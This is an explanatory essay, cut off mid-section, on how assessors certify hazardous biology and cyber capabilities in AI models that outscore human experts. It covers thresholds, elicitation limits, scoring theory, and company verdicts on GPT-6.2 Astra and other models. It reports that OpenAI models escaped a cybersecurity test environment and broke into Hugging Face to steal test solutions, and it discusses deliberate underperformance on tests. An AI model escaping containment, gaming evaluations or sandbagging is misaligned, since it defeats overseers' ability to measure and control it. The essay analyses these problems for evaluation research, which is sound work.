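# Assessing hazardous AI capabilities that exceed the best human and AI assessors

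## What does it take to certify a capability the assessor does not have?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause mass harm, or help someone else do it. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests during development and before release, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security, and they often ask outside specialists to run separate ones. The assessor is the person, team or model that sets the work and judges the result. An assessor who knows the subject better than the model can judge its work as a teacher marks an exam, but that advantage is shrinking. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute found that leading models outscored human specialists on a variety of biology and chemistry tests. Everyone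 who relies on these evaluations now needs to know what an assessor can still establish about a model that outperforms the available specialists.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes an outside assessment of an OpenAI model's relevance to biological misuse. SecureBio received access on 26 October 2026, sent preliminary findings four days later and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the model's public release. It tested several variants of the model, including an unreleased one without biological safeguards. That variant matters because a refusal to answer does not show whether the model could have answered.

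### What a result decides

A capability can be impressive without being dangerous. CSIS pictures a harmful outcome as a gate and an actor's money, expertise, equipment and materials as a ladder leading up to it. A model may supply some of what an actor lacks, but a novice and a state laboratory start with very different resources, so the same model can matter a great deal to one and hardly at all to the other. An evaluation therefore has to specify an outcome, an actor and the obstacle the model would remove.

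Developers write such specifications into their safety policies as capability thresholds, levels of ability that trigger stronger safeguards when a model reaches them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two levels, High and Critical. High covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and Critical covers those that open a new kind of route "with no ready precedent". In the two domains that matter most here, the definitions come to this:

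| Domain | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | The model gives novices (people with a basic technical background) "meaningful counterfactual assistance", beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, that enables them to create known threats | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or, once connected to equipment, completes the full production cycle of a regulated or novel biological threat without human intervention |
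| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to scaling attacks, either by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets" or by automating the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant flaws | The model, equipped with tools, finds and builds working zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws unknown to defenders) of every severity in many hardened critical systems, or plans and executes novel attacks from a high-level goal alone |

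Anthropic and Google DeepMind also use thresholds. Anthropic calls its chemical and biological thresholds CB-1 and CB-2, and Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "critical capability levels".

The step from High to Critical changes what an assessor has to know. In biology, High concerns known threats and help for novices, so a specialist can in principle recognise whether the model's help is correct. Critical concerns a threat that nobody has made, and help that improves on what an expert could do alone. The assessor has no established answer to compare with the model's, and nobody could responsibly create the threat to check it. OpenAI is more explicit about the automation of AI research, a separate category, where it lists "a superhuman research-scientist agent" as one sign of the Critical level.

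An assessor who wrongly concludes that a model has a hazardous capability wastes computing and delays useful work. Missing a capability the model does have leaves it with safeguards designed for a weaker model. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model rated High, and must halt further development of one rated Critical until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports what the company did after finding in August 2026 that a model called Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity. It kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until they could meet a stricter security standard, and it extended monitoring to every use of the model with tools. The company put the overhead of its monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing being monitored.

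Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was by then rewriting the framework. OpenAI still used both levels in November, when it rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes that rating.

### The assessor's four jobs

An assessor writes the tasks, elicits the model's best work, scores that work and interprets the score. Each of these jobs is harder in a different way when the model is stronger than the assessor.

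The tasks in a test are limited by the assessor's level, meaning the hardest work in the domain that the best available assessors can do or reliably check. Anyone who needs an answer key before setting a question cannot set questions beyond that level. A model that has passed it will answer nearly everything correctly, so the test cannot show whether the model is slightly or vastly better than the specialists. Test-writers may also leave out a threat because they have not thought of it. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the example of a language model also trained on genomic data, which might spot biological threats that people miss.

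Elicitation means getting a model to show its best performance through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training, and it can change a result greatly. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of a common class of memory flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. Barnett and Thiergart report that with this scaffold the model exploited 71% of the flaws on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. Human experts could see that the first figure was too low because they knew the flaws were exploitable and roughly how a competent person would exploit them. When no human has a skill, assessors don't know what good performance looks like, so they can't tell when to stop trying to elicit it.

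Further training runs into the same difficulty. Assessors can fine-tune a model (train it a little more on chosen examples) to bring out an ability it is not showing, but they first need suitable examples. Barnett and Thiergart point out that fine-tuning may work for known software vulnerabilities but fails for kinds that people have yet to discover. Some elicitation methods need no worked examples, only a way to tell success from failure, so the problem is most serious where outcomes are also hard to check.

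Scoring requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or the real outcome, or at least a judge who recognises good work. In cybersecurity, the target system often provides ground truth, since an exploit either runs or does not. A written plan for a biological experiment has no such built-in check. An expert grading a plan better than any they could have written may mark down a correct step because it is unfamiliar, or miss a subtle error. Scores are imprecise even when the experts could have written the plan themselves. OpenAI once had experts score participants' written answers on biological tasks and treated 8 out of 10 as a sign of concern, according to an essay calling for harder tests on the AI risk blog Planned Obsolescence. The researchers acknowledged that the number was fairly arbitrary and depended heavily on who did the judging.

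Assessors must interpret a test score to connect it to a threat. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, Batalis (2026), a biochemist at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a model that spots mistakes planted in written protocols has not thereby shown that it could help someone work out why an experiment went wrong. The two skills may well overlap, but that needs separate evidence. Specialists ordinarily fill such gaps from experience. They know which steps of a project people usually fail at, and they judge a model by whether it helps with those steps. But that experience comes from people using human methods, and it is a poor guide to the remaining obstacles if a model finds a different method.

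### Lower bounds and upper bounds

Proving that a model can do X takes a different kind of evidence from proving that it cannot. The model can do X if it succeeds under at least one combination of prompt, tools, training and number of attempts, so one checkable success is proof. Proving that it cannot do X means ruling out success under every such combination, which no single result can do. A success therefore gives a lower bound on what the model can do, while an upper bound would require evidence that it can do no more.

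A weak chess player who knows the rules can watch two strangers play and confirm a checkmate by checking that the king is under attack and no legal move can save it. She can do this even though she could not have found the winning combination herself. But she cannot tell how strong the winner is, because the moves of a good club player and a world champion look alike to her. If the winner loses the next game, she cannot tell whether he was outplayed, was tired or lost on purpose.

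Her certainty about the checkmate rests on a visible board and simple rules. Existence claims about AI models need an equivalent basis. The assessor must be able to verify the success, and the model must have achieved it using the ability under test. The second condition can fail. According to CSIS, in July 2026 OpenAI models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, where they obtained test solutions. A good score earned with stolen solutions would not have been evidence of the skills the test was meant to measure, although the break-in did establish a lower bound on the models' ability to attack real systems.

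Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations can establish lower bounds on a model's capability but cannot establish upper bounds as long as assessors measure capability by observed behaviour. No principled method exists for telling whether elicitation has drawn out the best a model can do. They also doubt that partial failure is reassuring, because a model with some of the skills needed for a dangerous task may learn the missing ones from material in its prompt while doing the task. Even a model that narrowly fails at every component might learn the skills this way.

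OpenAI has described its capability tests as giving both a lower bound and an upper bound. In its framework, it says that it regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. In its system card for the August 2026 release of GPT-5.6, the public document that reports the model's safety tests, it says that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". These statements are compatible only if the upper bound applies to reasoning effort alone. If more reasoning always helps, the maximum setting gives the highest score that changing reasoning effort can produce, but a better scaffold, more attempts or additional training might still raise the score.

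To rule out misuse, an assessor only has to show that no realistic attacker could find a set-up that gets the model to do the harmful thing. Barnett and Thiergart allow for this claim, which is easier to defend than the claim that no conceivable set-up would succeed. If the assessors are better at elicitation than the attackers and still fail, the attackers will probably fail too. Assessors have some advantages, such as access to versions without safety training and the freedom to fine-tune. Barnett and Thiergart think assessors can likely outdo amateurs, but are much less sure about states, whose abilities are secret. Assessors also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. And the advantage gives no protection against a model that acts on its own account, because such a model might use abilities that no human knows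 how to elicit.

### The inability argument

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists safety cases among the company's new processes. Clymer and colleagues (2024) called a safety case an "inability argument" if it is based on the claim that the model is "incapable of causing unacceptable outcomes in any realistic setting" (quoted in Planned Obsolescence). Such an argument is attractive because, if the model cannot do the harmful thing, nobody has to prove that its safeguards will hold or that its intentions are good.

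OpenAI relied on this kind of reasoning in its original system card for GPT-5.6. It judged the models to be below Critical in cybersecurity because the stronger ones could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in testing, "were unable to carry out" autonomous attacks from start to finish against hardened targets. Inferring that conclusion from the observation requires several premises, which depend on the assessor to different degrees.

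The scoring premise depends least on the assessor's expertise, because whether an attack reached its goal is a fact about the target system that a moderately skilled observer can establish. Much more expertise is needed to show that the test attacks represent the attacks that matter, so that a model that fails at them would also fail at any other route to the same harm. Someone has to have surveyed those routes, including the ones only a stronger attacker would see. The elicitation premise, that no better scaffold or longer run would have let the model combine its partial exploits into a complete attack, demands at least as much expertise. Only people who understand what a complete attack would still require can judge how far the model was from one.

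Finally, developers test at intervals and assume that each verdict holds until the next test. This is safe only if milder warning signs appear well before the dangerous ability does. Barnett and Thiergart found this safety buffer stated outright in the first policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and implicit in OpenAI's. They call the idea poorly supported, because a single advance could produce the warning sign and the dangerous ability at the same time.

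When a model is plainly weaker than its assessors, specialists can see its mistakes, explain them and say how much it would have to improve to gain a dangerous ability. The argument that it lacks this ability weakens as the model approaches the assessors' level, and can fail before anyone has demonstrated the ability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records such a case. On 7 August 2026, the company announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability in Astra. It no longer had grounds for saying that the model lacked this capability, although it did not claim to have seen the model do everything in the definition.

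### Easy tests and hard tests

The Planned Obsolescence essay describes a pattern in biological testing in which passing a test leads to a harder test instead of a decision, while failing one lets the developer relax. Models scored in the top 1% on Biology Olympiad questions, and sceptics replied that anyone could look up such facts. The UK institute commissioned questions that a web search would not answer, and models did as well as PhD students who had an hour for each question and free use of the internet. Those questions still tested knowledge, so they did not show whether models could help with laboratory work. Future House, a start-up that applies AI to science, tested whether models could troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The models fell well below PhD level, although only the human participants had been allowed tools. If a model passes that test too, a sceptic can say that a layperson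 would not know what to ask or would contaminate the samples.

This seems to contradict Barnett and Thiergart, who treat success as conclusive and failure as weak evidence, but the two accounts are about different claims. Passing a test proves the skill that the test measures. That skill is usually only one of many ingredients of the harm, so a pass does little to establish that the model could cause the harm. Failing suggests that the model lacks a necessary ingredient, which is reassuring if the ingredient really is necessary and the assessors have seen the model's best performance. A stronger model undermines both assumptions. A failed test is most reassuring when the test is easy and the assessor is competent.

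The essay proposes choosing a result that would change minds and working backwards from it. Its "gold standard" is a randomised trial in which non-experts try to make a relatively harmless virus from start to finish, half with an AI mentor and half with only the internet. Each would have $50,000, a secure laboratory fitted out like a garage and perhaps three months. The author concedes that people would still argue over who counts as a non-expert, which virus to use, and whether a 5% success rate should alarm anyone or whether it would take 50%. Settling these questions early matters because models might match experts on every existing test "as soon as 2025 or 2026" while decision-makers still found the evidence too weak to justify costly measures. In cybersecurity, that fear has proved at least partly wrong, since OpenAI restricted its work on Astra on the basis of a possibility. But an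 exploit demonstrates a capability far more directly than a written biology test can.

### What a score is evidence of

Underneath these disputes is the matter of how a number comes to say anything about ability. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, argue that a benchmark score is an inference, and that the inference presupposes a theory of what being capable consists in. Most evaluations adopt one without stating it. They average the results over all questions, which amounts to classical test theory, a model from the testing of people:

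φ = θ + ε

Here φ is the observed score, θ the true ability and ε a random error that averages to zero and has nothing to do with ability. Jo and Wilson object that the errors of AI models are often systematic. Phrasing, settings and context shift the results in particular directions, so a more realistic equation for question *i* is

φᵢ = θᵢ + s(xᵢ) + r(h) + g(c) + … + εᵢ

where s is the effect of how the question is put, r that of settings such as the randomness of the output, and g that of the surrounding context. The equation makes the problem with upper bounds visible. A low score may come from low ability, or from ordinary ability and a large negative shift, and the score alone cannot separate them. Jo and Wilson make ability recoverable by assuming that the effects of phrasing cancel out over all the natural ways of putting a question. That is a reasonable start for ordinary benchmarks.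 For a hazard test it is a risky assumption, because poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance both push the score down, and averaging does not remove a push that always goes the same way.

Item response theory, which many adaptive exams use, instead assumes in its simplest form that the probability of a correct answer is σ(θ − b), where θ is the test-taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question and σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0 to 1. Suppose a test has 50 questions of difficulty 2, the hardest that the assessors can write. Test-takers of ability 2, 5, 8 and 11 would on average answer 25, 47.6, 49.9 and 50.0 of them correctly. The steps in ability are equal, but the last two barely change the score. If a model answers every question correctly, the theory gives no finite best estimate of its ability, because a higher θ always fits a perfect score slightly better, so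 the assessors can only set a lower bound.

Cognitive diagnostic models, another family that Jo and Wilson describe, treat ability as a list of separate skills. In one version, a task requires all of its skills together. Suppose a harmful project needs ten skills and a model has nine. The model averages 90% when tested on each skill separately, but it fails the whole project almost every time until a tool or a knowledgeable user supplies the tenth skill, after which it succeeds almost every time. In another version, any one of several skills is enough. This fits a goal that an attacker can reach by many routes, so an assessor who claims the model is incapable has to rule out every route. An average of 90% could therefore describe a model that is harmless on its own, one that would become dangerous with a single added skill, or one that is already dangerous. To tell which, an assessor must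 know how the skills combine in the real task, and assessors begin to lack that knowledge when the model is better at the task than they are.

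## How are models that outscore the experts judged today?

In SecureBio's evaluation, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of questions about practical laboratory work with viruses. Virologists who took the test averaged 21.6%. Whether any specialist can still judge the model depends on how the virologists made the test and what each percentage measures.

### What the virology score measures

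Götting and colleagues (2025) worked with dozens of virologists with doctorates to produce the 322 troubleshooting questions in *Virology Capabilities Test (VCT)*. In each question, an experiment has failed or given an odd result, sometimes shown in an image, and the test-taker has to work out why or what to do next. People learn much of this at the bench and seldom write it down. Each question offers several statements, and an answer counts as correct only if the test-taker marks every true statement and no false one. For the expert baseline, virologists answered questions in their own specialities and could use the internet. They averaged 22.1% in the original paper, slightly above the figure in SecureBio's current chart. OpenAI's o3, a model from spring 2025, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the virologists.

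The scoring rule widens the gap between people and models because a question counts only if every statement in it is judged correctly. Suppose each question has six statements and a test-taker judges each one independently. The average virologist's score of 21.6% then corresponds to judging 77% of single statements correctly, and the model's 61% corresponds to 92%. If five average virologists vote on each statement and their errors are unrelated, the majority is right 92% of the time, so the panel also scores 61%. A real panel would probably do worse, because virologists share textbooks and habits and their errors overlap, but it could also discuss the questions, which this calculation ignores. A model can therefore outscore nearly every individual virologist while a small panel of them matches it.

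The answer key is also the work of a group. It scores 100% by construction, and GPT-6.2 Astra disagrees with it on about 39% of the questions. Each time, either the model or the key is wrong, and virologists can reopen the question, ask colleagues and, if necessary, run the experiment. The VCT is therefore still within the assessor's level, because specialists can judge the answers when they work together and have time to check. The 21.6% measures only what one specialist manages alone in a sitting.

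Comparing models with individual experts is no longer informative. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model exceeded every human expert's score on SecureBio's static tests, which ask for answers and involve no extended work. A later model can still match more of the answer key, but with no expert score above GPT-5.5's, the human baseline can't show how much that improvement matters.

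### Reading small changes

SecureBio's newer results need careful interpretation because several things besides ability can shift them by a few points. The scores are corrected by leaving out questions the model refused. Suppose a model refuses 20 questions out of 100 and gets 49 of the other 80 right. Its corrected score is 61%, but its score on the full set could have been between 49% and 69%, depending on how many of the refused questions it would have got right. If a model tends to refuse the questions closest to real hazards, the corrected score is least informative about those questions.

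GPT-6.2 Astra also scored only roughly three percentage points above the previous model, GPT-6 Astra. That gain is about as large as the spread among the four variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that SecureBio plotted, which scored from about 59% to 62%. Those variants share the same trained model and differ in their safeguards. SecureBio averaged at least ten runs of the test for each model, which reduces random variation but doesn't remove the effect of a different configuration.

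On other tests, the model improved modestly on questions about human pathogens but scored lower than its predecessor on molecular biology and highly specialised knowledge. SecureBio concluded that there was no distinct step change. The model also scored about 61% on SecureBio's revised version of the VCT, which makes it harder to find answers through shortcuts such as clues in the wording. This gives more confidence in the original virology score. If shortcuts had produced much of that score, the model should have scored lower on the revised test, unless the revised questions were easier in some other way.

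A test can also allow scores above the human result. In SecureBio's ReproBAIT, an AI agent reads published papers and tries to rebuild the biological AI tools they describe. The GPT-6.2 Astra variant without biological safeguards scored between 77.9% and 106.6% across the tasks, beating the published baseline on some of them. This works because a computational tool's performance can be measured, and a rebuilt tool can outperform the version its human authors published. When answers are graded against a key written by virologists, a model gets no credit for a better answer than theirs.

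The organisation METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It uses these times to estimate a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

The reason is partly statistical. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. Suppose the ten longest tasks each take a person 16 hours, and each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6. On average, a model with a 64-hour horizon would complete 7.7 of the ten, and a model with a 128-hour horizon would complete 8.6. One lucky run could therefore hide the difference between a week and a half of human work and three weeks. People can still judge three-week software projects, because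 they do them all the time and can tell whether the result works. METR's limit comes mainly from the cost of building and timing many more long tasks. More money and time could raise that limit, but they would not by themselves produce a biologist who recognises a threat that nobody has imagined.

### The November verdict on GPT-6.2

In November 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, based on very different evidence for each rating. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the model achieved control of program execution in 53.5% of attempts on a test built from recently disclosed browser flaws, against 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. The security firm Irregular found that the new model could discover and exploit unknown flaws in widely used systems. Irregular also set 15 challenges that no model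 solved. The tests were therefore hard enough to measure a stronger model, and assessors could see a success in the target system.

The evaluators still disagreed about progress. Irregular's results showed no improvement over GPT-6 Astra, according to thezvi, a blog that reviews system cards at length. But OpenAI didn't need the evaluators to agree about progress to rate the model Critical, because working attacks on previously unknown flaws are evidence of its capability even if it scores lower on other tests.

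In biology, OpenAI had to reach its verdict without such demonstrations. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) divides the biology tests into those that assess High capability, those that assess Critical capability, and "additional informational assessments". Judging by the section numbers thezvi cites, the outside tests by SecureBio and Sequitur Research, another evaluator, appear to be in the informational group. If so, OpenAI could take them into account, but the Critical verdict didn't formally depend on them.

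In thezvi's reading, results on the tests for High had slipped a little since the previous model, while results on the tests for Critical showed small net progress. He doubted that the model deserved a Critical rating in biology, but he was "not so confident" that it didn't. He added that he would worry more if OpenAI had not already rated the model Critical in cybersecurity. That makes sense to the extent that the two hazards share protections, such as secure storage of the model and monitoring of its use. But safeguards against biological misuse also need rules, which a cybersecurity rating doesn't supply, about which help to give and to whom.

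A High rating from OpenAI means that the company judged a model to meet its High threshold and did not judge it to meet the Critical one. Readers can easily mistake this for a finding that the model lacks Critical abilities. When OpenAI rated the earlier GPT-6 Astra High in biology and chemistry, the technology site Notebookcheck explained the rating as meaning that the model "cannot create a novel deadly virus or chemical threat entirely on its own yet". A model might stay at High because the assessors have good evidence of its limits, or because nobody has a test that would reveal a Critical ability. OpenAI treats the Critical threshold as one it may cross before long. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company writes that it is beginning to prepare for Critical capability in biology and is developing four representative scenarios to guide its threat analysis and safeguards.

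### Two experts look for new ideas

The most direct test of the novelty in the Critical definition was a pilot exercise, quoted at length in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026). OpenAI invited two leading experts in pandemic science to use a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards. They tried to elicit sensitive, non-public information about existing and new threats. They kept their prompts minimal and open-ended to imitate a non-specialist in the early stage of looking for dangerous ideas. They worked under strict information security and shared no details outside the testing group. They concluded overall that the model "shows weakness in our tests of open-ended biological threat ideation" and struggles to combine known concepts into creative or novel scenarios.

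Two such experts can judge some things well. They know the published field and presumably much that is unpublished, so they can tell whether the model has revealed a sensitive fact that they already knew. They can also recognise a familiar threat in new wording and spot a combination of ideas that contradicts basic biology. If the model kept returning familiar or muddled proposals, that is real evidence of weakness, even though the experts couldn't invent a better proposal themselves.

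Experts are less able to judge a proposal that is unfamiliar and looks wrong. In ordinary science, researchers can eventually settle the question by experiment. Many specialists doubted Barry Marshall and Robin Warren's claim that a bacterium plays a central role in peptic ulcers, and the evidence that changed their minds took years to build up. Evaluators cannot safely run such an experiment on a proposed pandemic threat, so they have to use the experts' first reaction as the final score.

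How much this matters depends on how often experts recognise a good new idea when they meet one. Call that probability *r*. Suppose a capable model would offer three good new ideas during an exercise and an incapable model would offer none. The chance that the experts miss all three is

(1 − r)³

If *r* is 0.9, the assessors miss all three only 0.1% of the time, so a report that the model is weak is nearly conclusive. If *r* is 0.2, they miss all three 51% of the time, and an assessor who started at even odds should still see a 34% chance that the model is capable after such a report. Nobody has published a value of *r* for threat ideation, and it probably isn't constant. It should be high for ideas one step beyond the literature and lower for ideas that depend on connections no specialist has made. The exercise is therefore more reassuring about a model slightly better than its assessors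 than about one far ahead of them.

Step-by-step explanations from the model could raise *r*, because experts can often follow an argument that they could not have constructed. Experts could also raise *r* by asking follow-up questions and checking individual claims against the literature. The minimal prompts in this exercise allowed less of this than a long technical conversation would have.

The pilot's prompts also imitated a different user from the one in the threshold. The first part of OpenAI's Critical definition in biology is about a model that enables an *expert* to develop a novel threat, but the pilot imitated someone who lacks specialist knowledge and says little. Minimal prompts have the advantage that any dangerous idea that emerges can be credited almost entirely to the model, while an expert's rich prompts may have supplied part of it. A success would therefore have been striking,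 but a failure doesn't show what an expert could do with the model, which is what the definition describes.

OpenAI's research on harmless proteins shows how much human input can matter. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, researchers told GPT-6 models where a small protein should attach to its target and what overall shape it should have. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding across five targets for proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs, though specialised models helped to supply sequences and select candidates. This doesn't contradict the pandemic experts, because a model may be poor at thinking of a goal but good at designing something to meet one it is given. Assessors therefore can't infer from weak ideation that a model is also weak at design.

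The public version of the verdict also lacks most of what a reader would need to weigh it. It omits the number of ideas, the experts' scoring scale and any result for human scientists given the same open prompts. Many competent researchers might look uncreative under those conditions. OpenAI explains that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful insights, which is a sound reason to withhold the ideas, but a human comparison would not necessarily require publishing them. Experts could rate a mix of model and human proposals without knowing which were which, and OpenAI could release only the average for each group. Assessors could estimate *r* in a harmless field by showing specialists unfamiliar proposals whose results are known but unpublished. OpenAI has begun to collect such unpublished results for Bio-Probe, an exploratory test of how well models predict experiments.

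### Laboratory work without a threshold for concern

The second part of the Critical definition describes a model that completes a whole production cycle once connected to equipment, so testing for it requires a sustained task. Sequitur Research ran such a test in simulation. According to the system card passages that Turner reproduces, GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless stand-in organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings, which represented several weeks of laboratory work. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, and nobody guided it once a run had started. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-funded facility whose resources the model could use.

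Unlike the virology questions, this test can reveal when a model that answers every question about a procedure correctly still loses track of a sample in the second week, or fails to notice that an early error has ruined everything after it. Small error rates compound over a long task. If a model completes each step of a 60-step project with 99% reliability, it has a 55% chance of finishing without an error. At 97% reliability, the chance is 16%. Recovering from mistakes can therefore matter more than a slightly better success rate on single steps, and only a test that lets the model continue after an error can measure that recovery.

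Sequitur found large improvements, according to thezvi, while SecureBio's results were mixed. Both findings can be true, because a model may gain little knowledge between two releases and still become much better at using what it knows over a long task. Thezvi suspects that the model did less than its best on some of the biology tests, which could also explain the difference.

OpenAI writes in the system card that it does not yet have a threshold for "concerning uplift", so the card gives no level at which Sequitur's result should cause concern. Assessors can say that a model did better than its predecessor, but no score would by itself change the rating. Setting a threshold would require knowing how success with harmless organisms in a simulated, well-equipped laboratory translates into success with dangerous ones in a real laboratory, and this is not yet known. The simulation may allow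 errors that would cause failure on real equipment. It may also give a low score to a sound but unusual procedure that its designers did not anticipate, and a model that knows more than they do would be the most likely to propose one.

Choosing a threshold after seeing the result would be worse than having none, because the assessors could place it just above whatever the model had achieved. With a provisional threshold set in advance, OpenAI would at least have to explain itself if a later model passed it. Passing the threshold would not have to mean that the model was Critical, but could, for instance, lead to a fuller study with real equipment and harmless organisms.

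### Anthropic's and Google's verdicts

In its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but concluded that the model had not reached CB-2, the company's threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic came to the same conclusion about the later Opus 5.5, which scores alongside GPT-6.2 Astra at the top of SecureBio's virology chart.

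Anthropic's two statements about Mythos 5 are consistent only if significant help to a capable team differs from help that takes the team to a novel weapon. The distinction is reasonable, but assessors can test for the first kind of help much more confidently than the second. A skilled team knows roughly how it would have tackled a problem alone, so it can report that a model saved it two weeks or caught a mistake in its plan. It can't make that comparison for an idea it would never have had. Anthropic's claim of uplift is therefore a lower bound that specialists can support from experience, while its claim about CB-2 is an upper bound that faces the same problem of recognition as OpenAI's expert exercise. The more help Anthropic concedes on known threats, the more its CB-2 claim depends on the distinction between the two kinds of help.

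Google stated that it could not rule out that Gemini 4 Argon had reached some of the company's critical capability levels. This statement is about what Google's tests could exclude, so it would still have been correct if Argon turned out to lack the abilities in question. Anthropic's conclusion about CB-2 is about the model itself, and a later demonstration of the ability could prove it wrong.

These verdicts are not a sound basis for ranking the models. Argon could be weaker than Mythos 5 in biology and still receive the more alarming verdict if Google requires stronger evidence before it rules out a capability, or if its tests are less informative. Each company also defines its own thresholds. To compare the three developers' models, a government would need the same outside assessor to test them all against one definition, and that assessor's limits would still affect the verdicts.

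### The "cannot rule out" rule

Like Google, OpenAI has used a "cannot rule out" rule, under which a developer adds safeguards once its tests can no longer show that a model lacks the capability. An ordinary threshold policy requires safeguards only once tests show that the model has it, so the rule shifts the burden of proof from those who suspect a hazard to those who deny one.

OpenAI applied the rule to biology in 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that in June the company expected successors of o3 to reach High and was mainly worried that they would help novices. Its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that creating wholly unknown biological threats was still in the future. The company then released ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, under the safeguards for High capability. According to a copy of the company's explanation kept by ConductAtlas,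 which tracks changes to companies' published documents, OpenAI did this as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

That precaution was relatively easy to take in biology. *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works to reduce the risks from weapons of mass destruction, describes OpenAI's view that building a biological weapon would take weeks or months of repeated requests. The company could therefore watch for patterns of misuse over time rather than block every question that sounded dangerous. This reasoning gets weaker as models improve, because a model that can give the same help in fewer exchanges leaves monitors less time and fewer signals to detect misuse.

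In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the company was following its 2025 approach to biology. The finding was preliminary, and OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the further assessment that followed. By the release in September, OpenAI (2026) was describing GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the Critical level, so in this case the early precaution proved justified within weeks.

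The case for the rule can be put in terms of expected cost. Let *p* be the probability that the model has the capability, *L* the loss if it does and the developer has not added safeguards, and *C* the cost of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent the loss, they are worth adding when

pL > C

If the loss would be 200 times the cost of protection, protection is justified once *p* exceeds 0.5%. An assessor can be far from convinced that a model is dangerous and still be unable to show that *p* is below that threshold. The rule also works when the model is more capable than the assessor, because she only has to report honestly that her tests no longer rule out the capability. She doesn't have to describe the model's full ability or recognise its best idea. Her ignorance then leads to more protection rather than less, and a developer that dislikes the result has a reason to fund better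 tests.

The most visible drawback of strict safeguards is the legitimate work they prevent. OpenAI restricted GPT-6.2 after a full Critical finding. The company acknowledges that the restrictions limit some legitimate research into software flaws, and that the new models are less useful than GPT-6 Astra for permitted security tasks, Infobae reports. A developer that applies similar restrictions because a model might have a dangerous ability hinders defenders in the same way, and sometimes the model will never have had that ability.

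Continuing to apply the rule may create a less visible problem. Once models surpass the assessor, her tests may be unable to rule out the capability in any new model. A result of "cannot rule out" would then reflect the limits of the tests and no longer distinguish one model from another. A developer would either keep every later model under its strictest safeguards or quietly lower its standard for ruling out the capability. No common standard prevents developers from lowering theirs, since each company decides for itself how much evidence is enough.

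Further testing can resolve doubt about a model's cybersecurity capabilities, as it did with Astra. Doubt about biological capabilities at the Critical level can't be resolved this way while the decisive experiment remains too dangerous to run, so a precaution could last indefinitely. This gives developers a strong incentive not to adopt one.

This may help explain why the rule has not so far governed OpenAI's Critical verdict in biology, although the rule's wording suggests a simpler reason. In August OpenAI wrote that Astra had shown "strong enough performance that we cannot rule out" the Critical level. On that wording, the rule applies only after a model does something alarming on a test, and ignorance alone does not trigger it. OpenAI could fairly answer that GPT-6.2 Astra did nothing comparable in biology, that two leading experts found it weak, and that progress on the tests for Critical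 capability was small. That answer depends on how well the tests can detect an alarming performance. Sequitur's test has no score that counts as alarming, and the two experts could raise an alarm only about an idea they recognised as dangerous.

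## When can real outcomes score a model that its assessors cannot?

The two pandemic experts could credit GPT-6.2 Astra only with ideas they recognised as dangerous. Assessors avoid this limit when a real outcome determines the score, such as an instrument reading that shows whether two proteins bind. They need to understand the outcome but not how the model achieved it.

### Why checking can be easier than doing

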